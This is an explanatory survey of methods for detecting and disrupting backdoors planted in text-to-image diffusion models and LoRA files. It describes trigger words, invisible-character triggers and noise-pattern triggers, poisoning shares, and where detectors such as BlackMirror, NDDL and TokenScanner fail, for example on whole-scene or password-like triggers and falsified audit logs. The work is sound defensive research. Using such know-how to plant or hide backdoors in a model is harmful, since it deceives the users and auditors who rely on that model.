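BlackMirror checks the same pictures for patches and styles at the same time. For patches, it tests whether any region looks pasted in although the prompt mentions no logo or watermark. For styles, it tests whether the picture has a style that wasn't requested in the prompt. Either test is positive whenever "yes" scores higher than "no".

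### One prompt worked by hand

Suppose a user submits the prompt "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window" with an invisible character in it that makes the model draw a cat instead of a dog. The BlackMirror tests include this backdoor, but the numbers below are invented.

The language model lists a dog, a bed and a window. The vision-language model detects a cat, a bed and a window all five times, a curtain three times and a lamp once. The vote discards the lamp. The bed and the window are safe, the cat and the curtain are additions, and the dog is an omission.

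Next, the program deletes safe objects to make prompts such as "a dog sleeps near the window" and "a dog sleeps on a bed", leaving the invisible character in place. It generates five pictures and gets these probabilities:

| Suspicious difference | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat present | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
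| Curtain present | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Dog absent | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The cat's score is above 0.999, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. The curtain appears only when the window is in the scene, and its low average indicates that it is an ordinary addition. The missing dog alone would not have been enough to flag the prompt, because the vision-language model did not entirely rule out that the sleeping animal was a dog.

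Without the invisible character, the model would draw a dog. Only the curtain would look suspicious, and the prompt would pass.

BlackMirror's threshold is so strict that a planted object has to appear clearly in all five pictures. If the cat had a probability of exactly 1 in four pictures and 0.99 in the fifth, the average would be 0.998 and BlackMirror would not flag it. A backdoor that worked 90% of the time, independently for each picture, would produce the object in all five pictures in only 59% of cases.

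### How well BlackMirror did

Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight backdoor settings in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model wrote the prompts, and half of them contained the trigger.

| Payload | Backdoor | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1, BlackMirror | F1, UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | BadT2I | 90% | 14% | 87.0 | 66.7 |
| | EvilEdit | 86% | 10% | 85.7 | 60.9 |
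| | Textual Inversion | 96% | 0% | 97.8 | 63.0 |
| | Rickrolling | 100% | 4% | 98.0 | 94.6 |
| Fixed image | VillanDiffusion | 100% | 28% | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Patch added | BadT2I | 96% | 16% | 90.6 | 68.9 |
| Style changed | Rickrolling | 100% | 20% | 90.9 | 62.5 |
| | BadT2I | 96% | 28% | 85.7 | 71.0 |

On average, BlackMirror caught 95.42% of triggered prompts, wrongly flagged 15.09% of clean ones and had an F1 of 89.46. UFID's average F1 was 72.29, and it flagged nearly half of the clean prompts. UFID did better than BlackMirror only on the fixed image, the payload that suits UFID best. BlackMirror's F1 was close to that of some detectors that read the model's internal values.

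The persistence check accounts for much of this. Without it, BlackMirror flagged 93.06% of clean prompts on average, and every clean prompt in seven of the eight settings. Almost any generated picture differs from its prompt in some way, so treating every mismatch as evidence of a backdoor would not separate triggered prompts from clean ones.

The rates in the table all match whole-number counts from about 50 prompts per setting, so each is based on few cases. In the first row, the false positive rate corresponds to 4 false alarms among 28 clean prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 33%. The team also counted a triggered prompt as clean if the payload failed to appear, so the 95% applies only to prompts on which the backdoor worked. That is reasonable for a filter, since a failed trigger does the user no harm.

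The threshold of 0.999 gave the best balance on these same backdoors, so the results could look better than they would on new ones. For BadT2I's cat, lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the false positive rate from 14% to 50%, and raising it to 0.9999 cut the true positive rate from 90% to 50%. A second experiment with different planted content is reassuring, because BlackMirror caught 90.06% of triggered prompts and flagged 10.96% of clean ones, for an F1 of 88.49.

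The exception in the second experiment was a backdoor that turned motorbikes into bikes, for which BlackMirror detected only 52% of triggered prompts. In one step, BlackMirror has the language model treat two objects as the same if one is a typical example of the other. Because "bike" can mean a motorbike, the detector may have discarded the evidence before the persistence check.

The persistence check also relies on innocent mistakes going away when the prompt changes, but some don't. If a clean model always leaves out a small object or puts a saucer under a cup, BlackMirror could flag this just as it would a planted payload. This may cause some of the remaining false alarms.

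Deleting safe objects could cause the opposite error, missing a backdoor, when the trigger is a whole scene, such as Chen and colleagues' cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. If BlackMirror deleted the garden, the planted content might disappear and so be taken for an ordinary mistake. The eight settings included no trigger of this kind.

Both detectors also make image generation much slower. BlackMirror took an average of 25.5 seconds per prompt and UFID took 24.0, mostly to generate the extra pictures. A version of UFID that generated 15 pictures per prompt took 47 seconds on a single graphics card, while methods that needed only one picture took about three seconds. Li, Xu and colleagues used a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they expect BlackMirror to improve with better models. It would still need to generate extra pictures,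 however.

### Disrupting a trigger without detecting it

UFID and BlackMirror change the prompt in ways that should leave the trigger intact. A service could instead change every prompt to try to break any trigger, without finding out which prompts had one.

*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes small changes to the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. It replaces unusual characters with the ordinary letters they resemble, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and adds or removes a few letters. For example, "white cat" might become "white gato", and "beautiful car" "beautful car". The model can usually still follow the request, but the prompt no longer contains the exact trigger.

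In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for both Rickrolling and Textual Inversion. For VillanDiffusion, it fell from 99% or 100% to 28% or 30%, depending on the trigger. Image quality, measured by FID, did not get worse.

A later test was less encouraging, because many backdoors also respond to words close in meaning to the trigger. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that changing "beautiful cat" to "pretty neko" still produced the planted zebra. On another EvilEdit trigger, replacing words with synonyms left the attack success rate at 100%. The 2024 method reduced that rate to 63% with CLIP as the judge and 32% with GPT-4o, but its FID was 85, compared with 38 for the newer method (lower is better). Its random letter changes also sometimes altered the prompt's meaning, turning a cat into a car or a pen into a pan.

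The newer method, PEPPER, has a language model rewrite the prompt with words that are far from the original in meaning but describe something that looks similar. A "latte coffee" might become a "beige beverage". It also adds a few unobtrusive details, because many backdoors work less well in long prompts. On the EvilEdit trigger that synonyms failed to stop, PEPPER cut the attack success rate to 1% or less.

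PEPPER also worked in longer prompts against eight of nine triggers, for which no more than 17% of the pictures showed the payload. The exception was VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee", which still worked 81% of the time when measured with CLIP and 73% with GPT-4o. UFID detects this backdoor well, and combining it with PEPPER reduced the two figures to 9% and 0%.

EvilEdit's low success rates in longer prompts are weak evidence that PEPPER works, because the backdoor already failed in such prompts without any defence. Rewriting also affects every clean prompt, so users may get pictures that differ from what they asked for. If the rewriting works, the payload never appears, so the service doesn't learn that its model has a backdoor.

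### When no prompt contains the trigger

Newer detectors examine the model's internals. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) probes the cross-attention mechanism, and Li, Liu and colleagues' detector tracks internal values across denoising steps. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, September 2026) still gives UFID and BlackMirror as its examples of black-box input-level detection.

They also point out that input-level methods can't directly determine whether a LoRA has a backdoor if the trigger is absent from the prompts. The same is true of a whole model. Suppose a buyer runs 10,000 ordinary prompts through BlackMirror, none of which contains the trigger. At the average speed in the tests, this would take about three days. At the average false positive rate, BlackMirror would flag about 1,500 prompts, all of them false alarms, and a clean model could easily produce just as many.

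## What do the model's internal signals show when a triggered prompt is run?

Several of the model's internal signals differ measurably between triggered and clean prompts. The newest detector that uses these signals classified 97% to 99% of prompts correctly in its developers' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Such detectors are similar to power measurement in chips because they record how the model makes the picture, while UFID and BlackMirror check only the result.

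A dormant hardware trojan still draws current, however, whereas these detectors look for the effect of a trigger in the prompt being run. They are also input-level detectors, so they find nothing until someone types the trigger. Unlike most power measurements, they don't require a clean copy of the product, because clean prompts run through the suspect model serve as the reference. A trigger's effect has to stand out from the ordinary differences between prompts, such as one about a beach and one about a motorbike, just as a hardware trojan's effect has to stand out from process variation.

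### Attention maps that become alike

The earliest of these detectors, *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture each word had its effect. In a clean prompt such as "blonde man with glasses near beach", each word's map has its own shape. Adding a trigger gives all the maps nearly the same shape. The team attributes this to the trigger, which must suppress the other words' influence for the planted picture to appear.

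T2IShield averages each word's map over 50 denoising steps. A simple version flags the prompt if the maps are too close to their common average. A finer version calculates how the maps vary together and feeds the result to a classifier. T2IShield used 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered ones to set the threshold and train the classifier. Its F1 was 88.9 on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the same two backdoors that had supplied the triggered examples. A buyer would have to plant their own backdoors to get such examples, and the detector might still miss an unknown backdoor that behaved differently.

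The same four researchers later measured how quickly the maps change, in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. CLIP's tokenizer ends every prompt with a special token, whose vector summarises the whole prompt. With a clean prompt, attention moves from this end token to the important words during denoising, so the end token's map changes faster than the other maps do on average. With a trigger, it changes more slowly. The researchers suggest that the planted association keeps attention from spreading to the rest of the prompt, but they did not test this intuition separately.

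The simpler version of the method subtracts the average change in the other maps from the change in the end token's map. The result is mostly positive for clean prompts and mostly negative for triggered ones. A second version also models how the maps affect each other. Its AUC averaged 0.88 over five backdoors, with a high of 0.998 for Rickrolling and a low of 0.61 for BadT2I, which replaced a single object in these tests. It reached 0.98 on IBA, the backdoor triggered by sentence structure. Both versions need only the first five or six denoising steps, so a check takes about 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield.

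This method still needs triggered examples to set its threshold. For each kind of backdoor, the researchers planted six with different triggers, then used four for calibration and two for testing. They also calibrated on one kind and tested on all five. The second version's average AUC was 0.90 when calibrated on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, and lower when calibrated on any of the other three.

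### Neurons that react too strongly to one word

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), Zhai, Li and colleagues investigated why T2IShield works on some backdoors and not others. They masked words in triggered prompts and recorded how neuron activations changed. Masking an ordinary word barely changed the activations with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but still changed them with BadT2I and EvilEdit, so T2IShield has the same weakness as UFID. The simple version of T2IShield had an AUC of only 0.51 on BadT2I's patches.

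Masking the trigger had an unusually large effect in all four cases. The paper's detector, NaviT2I, looks for a word with this much influence. It replaces each content word in turn with a blank padding token, runs one denoising step, and adds up the changes in activity across the network's layers. It then divides this total by how far the text encoder's output moved, because removing an important word naturally causes a larger change. The prompt's score is the highest of these ratios divided by the average of those left after excluding roughly the top quarter.

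Suppose a prompt has six content words with ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The lowest four average 1.0, so the score is 3.0. NaviT2I's threshold is the average score of a set of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If the clean scores averaged 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold would be 2.08 and the detector would flag this prompt.

A margin of 1.2 standard deviations is narrow. If clean scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of them lie above it, or about 1,150 false alarms in 10,000 clean prompts.

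Masking one word at a time can also expose a trigger of several words. If a backdoor responds only to "beautiful cat", masking either word deactivates it.

Zhai and colleagues had two reasons for using only the first step. They proved that, in a well-trained model and under certain conditions, the prompt's effect on the predicted noise shrinks exponentially as the noise level falls. They also switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generating a picture. The finished picture matched whichever prompt came first, even when the other was used for more of the steps.

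In eight backdoor settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I had an average AUC of 0.96 and classified 89.3% of prompts correctly. EvilEdit was the hardest backdoor to detect, with an accuracy of 71.7%. The test captions had about six content words each, so NaviT2I ran about seven single steps per prompt. This took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for T2IShield on the same type of graphics card.

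### Noise predictions that jump

At neighbouring denoising steps, a model usually predicts similar noise. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that a trigger makes the predictions change abruptly at certain steps. Their explanation is that generation has to leave its normal path to reach the planted content. They call their measure temporal noise consistency, or TNC, although a high value means that the predictions are inconsistent:

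TNC<sub>*t*</sub>(*c*) = MSE(*ε̂<sub>t</sub>*(*c*), *ε̂*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*c*)).

Here *c* is the prompt and *ε̂<sub>t</sub>*(*c*) is the noise the network predicts at step *t*. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between corresponding values in the two predictions. If each prediction contained only three values, say (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) at one step and (0.4, −0.2, 0.3) at the next, the TNC would be (0.01 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017.

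To set the threshold, the tester runs 500 clean prompts and calculates the average TNC, *μ<sub>t</sub>*, and its standard deviation, *σ<sub>t</sub>*, at each step. The limit for that step is

*τ<sub>t</sub>* = *μ<sub>t</sub>* + *k<sub>t</sub>σ<sub>t</sub>*.

The multiplier *k<sub>t</sub>* is 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary most and 6 at the step where they vary least. Suppose the standard deviation *σ<sub>t</sub>* ranges from 0.002 to 0.010 over the monitored steps. A step with a standard deviation of 0.006 is halfway through that range, so its multiplier is 4.25. If the average at that step is 0.020, the limit is 0.020 + 4.25 × 0.006 = 0.0455. The detector flags a prompt as soon as one step exceeds its limit.

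The multiplier varies because the detector checks about 30 steps, which gives a clean prompt many chances to cause a false alarm. If the steps were independent and normally distributed, a multiplier of 2.5 throughout would flag about 17% of clean prompts. Neighbouring steps are related, so the real figure would be lower. With a multiplier of 6 throughout, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss weaker triggers. As a compromise, it sets the tightest limits on the early steps, where the trigger's effect is usually clearest.

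In tests of five backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average detection accuracy was 86.1% and the average AUC was 0.91. Accuracy was 96% for VillanDiffusion but only about 75% for EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor. The disturbance was concentrated in roughly the first fifth of the denoising steps for BadT2I but extended over the first three fifths for EvilEdit and DreamBooth, so a detector that checks only the first step can miss a backdoor that acts later.

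### An audit without the weights

TNC is a grey-box method because it needs the noise predictions but not the weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues designed it for companies that offer image generation as a service and won't disclose their models. Such a company may have unknowingly downloaded a backdoored model and then fine-tuned it on private data.

In the proposed arrangement, the auditor is a government agency or a platform that offers models from several providers. A contract requires the provider to share the noise predictions recorded while its model generates pictures, and a small set of clean prompts for calibration. The auditor runs the detector on these logs and reports which prompts looked suspicious and at which steps. The provider then repairs the model by retraining it on those steps.

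The repair starts from one flagged prompt, which a language model expands into 100 variants. In tests on four backdoors, the repair took about three minutes on one data-centre graphics card and cut the average attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%. Average image quality on clean prompts stayed about the same, although quality fell for three of the four models.

Noise logs reveal less about a model than its weights do, but a provider might worry that someone could use them to copy the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore suggest an optional secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that would receive the encrypted logs, release only the result and the suspicious steps, and then delete the logs. They did not build or test it.

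The logs would be manageable in size. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts 16,384 noise values per step for a standard picture, so 50 steps produce about 820,000 values, or 1.6 megabytes at two bytes each. The logs must also include the generation settings. One of these, the guidance scale, controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt. Detection became much worse when the clean reference used a different guidance scale from the logged picture, so the auditor would need a separate reference for each scale in use.

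A larger weakness is that the company under audit supplies the evidence. This works for a provider that has itself been deceived and wants to find out. But a dishonest provider could edit the logs or leave out incriminating ones, and the auditor would have no weights to check them against.

### Disturbing the attention on purpose

All the detectors above except NaviT2I record the generation process without changing it. SET, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturbs the cross-attention and measures the response. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor *λ* before the network turns them into weights. A small factor makes the weights more equal, and a large one gives nearly all the weight to one token. If three tokens have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, a factor of 0.2 changes them to about 39%, 34% and 27%, while a factor of 7 gives the first token 99%.

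During the first five denoising steps, SET applies factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and records how much each one changes the output of several cross-attention layers. A small neural network converts these changes into a point, and SET flags the prompt if that point is too far from the centre of the points for 1,000 clean prompts.

SET is based on the idea that a backdoor changes how words steer the picture, so the model should respond differently to the disturbance when the prompt contains a trigger. The paper proves that, for factors close to 1, the average response grows in proportion to (*λ* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. If the constant of proportionality differs between clean and triggered prompts, their average responses must differ too. The proof assumes this difference and doesn't show that backdoors cause it. Depending on the backdoor, a trigger can increase or reduce the response, so SET measures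 distance from the clean centre.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET's average AUC over five backdoors was 0.95, including 0.93 for IBA. Its average accuracy was 84.8%, but only about 65% for both IBA and EvilEdit. For these two backdoors, SET often scored triggered prompts higher than clean ones, but its threshold separated the two groups poorly.

SET's results are also very sensitive to its settings. With 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.62. With 1,200 it fell to 0.45, which is worse than guessing, but with 1,500 it was 0.70. Using three denoising steps instead of five gave an AUC of 0.42, and seven gave 0.68. According to the paper, too few clean prompts describe normal behaviour badly and too many make the normal region too broad, but that doesn't explain why 1,500 worked better than 1,200. A buyer without triggered prompts could not tell whether the chosen settings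 had worked, so the 0.95 is weak evidence of how SET would perform on an unfamiliar model.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

Each method described so far looks for one sign of a backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues instead trained a program to predict how a normal run develops. Their detector, NDDL, treats any large departure from that prediction as suspicious. It resembles the chip detector that learned to predict the next power measurement from clean traces.

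At each step *t*, NDDL summarises the state of the model in a list of *d* numbers, *r<sub>t</sub>*. Some describe the attention, such as how widely it is spread over the words. Others describe the partly denoised picture and the predicted noise, including their strength, fine detail and change since the previous step. A small neural network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next list, *r̂*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. The prediction error is

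*E<sub>t</sub>* = |*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *r̂*<sub>*t*+1</sub>|<sup>2</sup> / *d*.

NDDL averages this error over short windows of about five steps and takes the highest window average as the prompt's score, *S*. It then compares the score with a threshold set from other clean prompts:

threshold = *μ* + *mσ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the clean scores, and *m* controls how cautious the detector is.

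Suppose the clean scores average 0.040 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the tester chooses *m* = 2. The threshold is then 0.050. A new prompt has window averages of 0.038, 0.041, 0.063, 0.047, 0.039 and 0.036. Its score is 0.063, so NDDL flags it. The average over all six windows is 0.044, which is below the threshold, so averaging the whole run could hide a brief disturbance.

If the clean scores followed a bell curve, *m* = 2 would flag about 2.3% of clean prompts and *m* = 3 about 0.1%. The true rates could be higher, because the highest of several values tends to have a longer upper tail than a bell curve. A tester can check this by counting false alarms on clean prompts not used to set the threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues do not report their value of *m* or how many clean prompts they used.

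They also worked out how large a trigger's effect must be to guarantee detection. If the network's prediction for a normal step is never off by more than *η*, and the trigger pushes the next state off its normal course by *δ*, the error on that step is at least *δ* − *η*. This error is certain to exceed every clean error when *δ* is more than 2*η*. A more accurate predictor can therefore detect weaker triggers, but a given backdoor may still not push the state far enough.

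NDDL's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% over the five backdoors on which the team also tested UFID. One of the five, MasqLoRA, hides in a LoRA file. On BadT2I, NDDL's accuracy was 99% with all three signals combined, but only 63.5% with attention alone, 59.5% with the partly denoised picture alone and 58.7% with the noise alone. TNC classified about 94% of BadT2I prompts correctly from noise predictions alone, so NDDL's result for noise is probably weak because its summary leaves out useful information.

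The middle third of the denoising steps was the most informative for NDDL, and the earliest steps were the least. NaviT2I can use early steps because it measures the effect of masking a word, which appears immediately. NDDL measures departures from the normal course of denoising, which may take several steps to build up, so it has to let the picture develop much further before it can reach a decision.

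After NDDL flags a prompt, it can search for the trigger by replacing each word with neutral ones such as "the" or "some" and checking whether the score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of those with a sentence trigger. The tester can then put the suspected trigger into new prompts and check the images to confirm whether the model has a backdoor.

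### Larger models and diffusion transformers

The table gives the average results each team reported on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (1.5 for NDDL). The tests used different prompts and backdoors, so the figures are not a ranking of the methods.

| Detector | Access | Prompts needed for calibration | Models tested | Backdoor settings | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | White-box | 3,000 clean, 3,000 triggered | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2 | F1 88.9 |
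| Dynamic Attention Analysis | White-box | Clean and triggered | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Realistic Vision 6 | 5 | AUC 0.88, F1 79.5 |
| NaviT2I | White-box | A small clean set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 | 8 | AUC 0.96, accuracy 89.3% |
| TNC | Grey-box | 500 clean | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 3 Medium, SDXL | 5 | AUC 0.91, accuracy 86.1% |
| SET | White-box | 1,000 clean | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5 | AUC 0.95, accuracy 84.8% |
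| NDDL | White-box | Clean only, number not given | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, SDXL, PixArt-α | 5 | AUC 0.98, accuracy 98.1% |

Like Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL removes the noise with a U-Net. NDDL's accuracy on SDXL was almost unchanged, averaging 98.0%. TNC's accuracy fell from 83.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 78.5% on SDXL, and was only 66% for EvilEdit.

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and PixArt-α use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, so some detectors need changes or don't work at all. Zhai and colleagues say T2IShield can't be extended to these models because it relies on the U-Net's attention maps. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise in the same way, so Wang, Gu and colleagues had to change their detector to measure the difference between successive states of the picture instead of the difference between noise predictions. The changed detector classified 77% of prompts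 correctly for one BadT2I trigger and 85% for another.

NaviT2I's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 88.7% when Rickrolling replaced the whole prompt and 74.3% when it changed only the style. NDDL's accuracy was 91.2% for Rickrolling on the same model and 92.3% on PixArt-α. These results show that internal signals can reveal a trigger in a transformer too, but each team tried only one family of backdoor on Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5. The transformer tests also didn't include FLUX.1, one of the models that Dai and colleagues backdoored.

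## Can a model's backdoor be found before anyone uses the trigger?

A tester who can read the weights can often find a backdoor in a LoRA file before anyone uses the trigger. TokenScanner, the program that Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, flagged 96.55% of backdoored LoRAs in their tests without generating any images, but it also flagged 10.95% of harmless ones. There is much less evidence that backdoors can be found in complete models.

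TokenScanner uses a LoRA's weights to choose which words to try as triggers, much as the best logic tests use a chip's netlist to choose test vectors before the chip ships.

### Triggers hidden in the starting noise

Earlier model-level detectors looked for a different kind of trigger. Some diffusion models take no prompt and simply turn random noise into, for example, a face. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes such a model produce a chosen picture whenever the starting noise contains a certain pattern, such as a grey box. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, write the triggered noise as

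*x*′ = *g* + *γx*,

where *x* is ordinary noise, *g* is the pattern and *γ* is a number that scales the noise.

Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse try to reconstruct *g* from the suspect model. Because *g* is a grid of numbers, a program can start with a guess, measure how much the model's response looks like a backdoor, and adjust every number slightly to strengthen that response. The methods differ in what they measure. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) explains that Elijah uses the shift a pattern causes in the first denoising step, while TERD compares how the model denoises two noises with the same pattern added to each.

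Diff-Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the generated pictures alike. Clean models also have such patterns, but the resulting pictures are usually meaningless, such as a plain black square. Diff-Cleanse therefore steers its search away from extremely simple or extremely noisy pictures. In tests on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, its accuracy was close to 100%. Elijah and TERD did much worse in Truong and Le's tests when the poisoned share of the training data was low or the pattern was complex.

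These methods don't carry over to word triggers. A word in the prompt leaves the starting noise unchanged, so there is no pattern in it to reconstruct. Searching the prompt is harder because tokens come from a fixed list, so a program can't move 1% of the way from one word to another to see whether the response gets stronger. Diff-Cleanse's test for similar pictures would also be weak against a backdoor that only replaces dogs with cats, for the same reason that UFID is. Jiang and colleagues exclude word triggers from their method's scope and suggest checking the text encoder or the generated pictures instead.

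### How TokenScanner searches the vocabulary

A program can check every token in a fixed list. Generating a picture for each one would take more than a day, so TokenScanner instead calculates how strongly the LoRA responds to each token.

The program first adds every token to the end of four templates: "a photo of", "a person with", "an object near" and "a landscape containing". The base model's text encoder converts each phrase into vectors, and the program keeps the vector at the token's position, *h*(*w*, *p*), where *w* is the token and *p* the template.

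The next step measures the effect of the LoRA's weight changes on that vector. In cross-attention, a word's vector passes through two tables of weights. The key table helps determine which parts of the picture respond to the word, and the value table determines what information they receive. Both tables take only text as input, so the program can calculate their response without starting a picture. For the denoising network, the token's score is

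*S*(*w*) = median over *p* and *l* of |Δ*W*<sub>*K*,*l*</sub> *h*(*w*, *p*)| × |Δ*W*<sub>*V*,*l*</sub> *h*(*w*, *p*)|.

Here Δ*W*<sub>*K*,*l*</sub> and Δ*W*<sub>*V*,*l*</sub> are the LoRA's changes to the key and value tables in layer *l*, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Taking the median keeps one unusual template or layer from determining the score. If the LoRA also changes the text encoder, a second score measures how far the token's vector moves when the LoRA is switched on.

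Liu and Zhang explain why a trigger should score highly by looking at how training changes the weights. Each training example that contains the trigger adds a small change in the direction of the trigger's vector. After *n* such examples, the total is roughly

Δ*W* ≈ −*η*(*δ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *δ<sub>n</sub>*)*h<sub>t</sub>*<sup>T</sup>,

where *η* is the learning rate, *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the error signal from example *i*, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the trigger's typical vector. The response to any token is then proportional to *h<sub>t</sub>* · *h*(*w*, *p*), which is large when the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the trigger's.

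Suppose each token's vector had only two numbers and the trigger's was (1, 0). A related word at (0.8, 0.6) would get 0.8 times the trigger's response, and an unrelated word at (0.1, 0.995) would get 0.1 times. The score multiplies two responses, so the three tokens would score 1, 0.64 and 0.01. This is why words close to the trigger also score highly, as "fashionable" may if the trigger is "fashion".

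A high score isn't suspicious by itself, since an honest LoRA also responds strongly to some words. TokenScanner therefore measures how concentrated the scores are:

*A* = (sum of the 5 highest scores) / (sum of the 20 highest scores).

*A* would be 0.25 if all 20 scores were equal, and 50/80, or 0.625, if the top five were 10 each and the other fifteen were 2 each. For the text encoder, the program uses the highest score instead.

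TokenScanner then compares the result with those of benign LoRAs that change the same parts of the model. A LoRA that changes both parts gets the higher of its two percentile ranks. TokenScanner flags any LoRA at or above the 90th percentile of the benign reference set, so the threshold largely determines the false positive rate in advance.

Finally, the program lists the highest-scoring tokens as candidate triggers. The tester puts them into prompts and looks at the pictures. This is an ordinary functional test with a short list of inputs. At two seconds per picture, trying five candidates with four seeds each takes 40 seconds.

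### What TokenScanner found and missed

Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored LoRAs, 120 in each of seven settings, and 840 popular benign ones from public sharing sites. All were for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family.

| Backdoor | Part the LoRA changes | Flagged | Trigger token ranked first | Trigger token in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | Both | 100% | 74.17% | 99.17% |
| MasqLoRA, style | Both | 100% | 82.50% | 100% |
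| PoisonLoRA, common keyword | Denoising network | 95.83% | 82.50% | 98.33% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret keyword | Denoising network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network | 80.00% | 86.67% | 98.33% |
| Rickrolling, style | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, a trigger token was among the top five in 99.40% of cases. The scan took about 0.4 seconds for LoRAs that change only the denoising network and 3.4 seconds when it included the text encoder, excluding the time to load the model and prepare stored values.

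TokenScanner missed 29 backdoored LoRAs, 24 of them from VillanDiffusion. But even for VillanDiffusion, it ranked a trigger token in the top five for 118 of the 120 LoRAs. A tester with enough time could therefore try the top five tokens of every LoRA, including those that TokenScanner doesn't flag.

In the 99.40% figure, a case is a success if the program finds any one token of a longer trigger. Partial matches are still useful, because most fragments and close neighbours of a trigger also activated the backdoor. The tester still has to recognise the payload by checking whether the picture matches the LoRA's description, since the advertised keyword of a LoRA without a backdoor may also rank highly.

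Public LoRAs differ from the test backdoors in many ways, so a detector might respond to an unusual training procedure instead of a backdoor. To check this, Liu and Zhang trained 120 benign LoRAs for each applicable setting, with the same configuration but no backdoor. They left out PoisonLoRA's secret-keyword version because it edits existing weights directly. TokenScanner flagged none of the benign LoRAs, which is good evidence that it responds to the backdoor, at least in the settings they checked.

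The results depend on the detection threshold and the use of templates. Moving the threshold to the 95th percentile halved the false positive rate to 5.24% but lowered the true positive rate to 84.29%. Scanning tokens without templates lowered the true positive rate to 58.57%, although a single template was enough to reach 95%.

Liu and Zhang also tried four triggers on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two models with different architectures. TokenScanner flagged every backdoored LoRA at a 10% false positive rate, except those with a trigger that looked like a password. That trigger raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five scores no longer stood out from the top 20. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored detection to 100%, but a tester who didn't know the trigger would have no obvious reason to choose those numbers.

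The program also needs the base model's weights and a set of benign LoRAs of the same kind. Liu and Zhang used 200, but had to train 60 of them because few public LoRAs change only the text encoder. For a complete model, a tester could subtract the base weights to get Δ*W*. Liu and Zhang did this in a separate version that checks individual prompts, but they ran their model-level tests only on LoRAs. They also didn't test Chen, Jiang and colleagues' backdoor, which responds to a whole scene. The program could miss that backdoor because the four templates test one token at a time, and the scene's words might produce a strong response only when they appear together.

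### Few samples can still be a large share

Liu and Zhang took one example of each backdoor and varied the share of training prompts that contained the trigger. As the share rose, the trigger token generally ranked higher. They call this trigger exposure amplification.

Poisoned samples made up 77% of Dai and colleagues' training sets and 100% of Huang and colleagues' most successful ones. Judged by share alone, backdoors like these should leave a clear signal, even when planted with only a few samples.

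In the formula for Δ*W*, *n* is the number of training examples with the trigger, but training usually goes through a small set many times. Ten poisoned pairs processed 100 times each would contribute 1,000 changes to the weights. Under this approximation, they could leave as strong a trace as 1,000 pairs processed once each.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of training data affects the raw scores. The VillanDiffusion LoRAs were trained on much more data than the public LoRAs and had higher scores. When Liu and Zhang used the highest token score instead of the top-five ratio, TokenScanner flagged every VillanDiffusion LoRA. They rejected this version because it could be detecting large training sets instead of backdoors. The ratio avoids much of this problem because doubling every score leaves the ratio unchanged.

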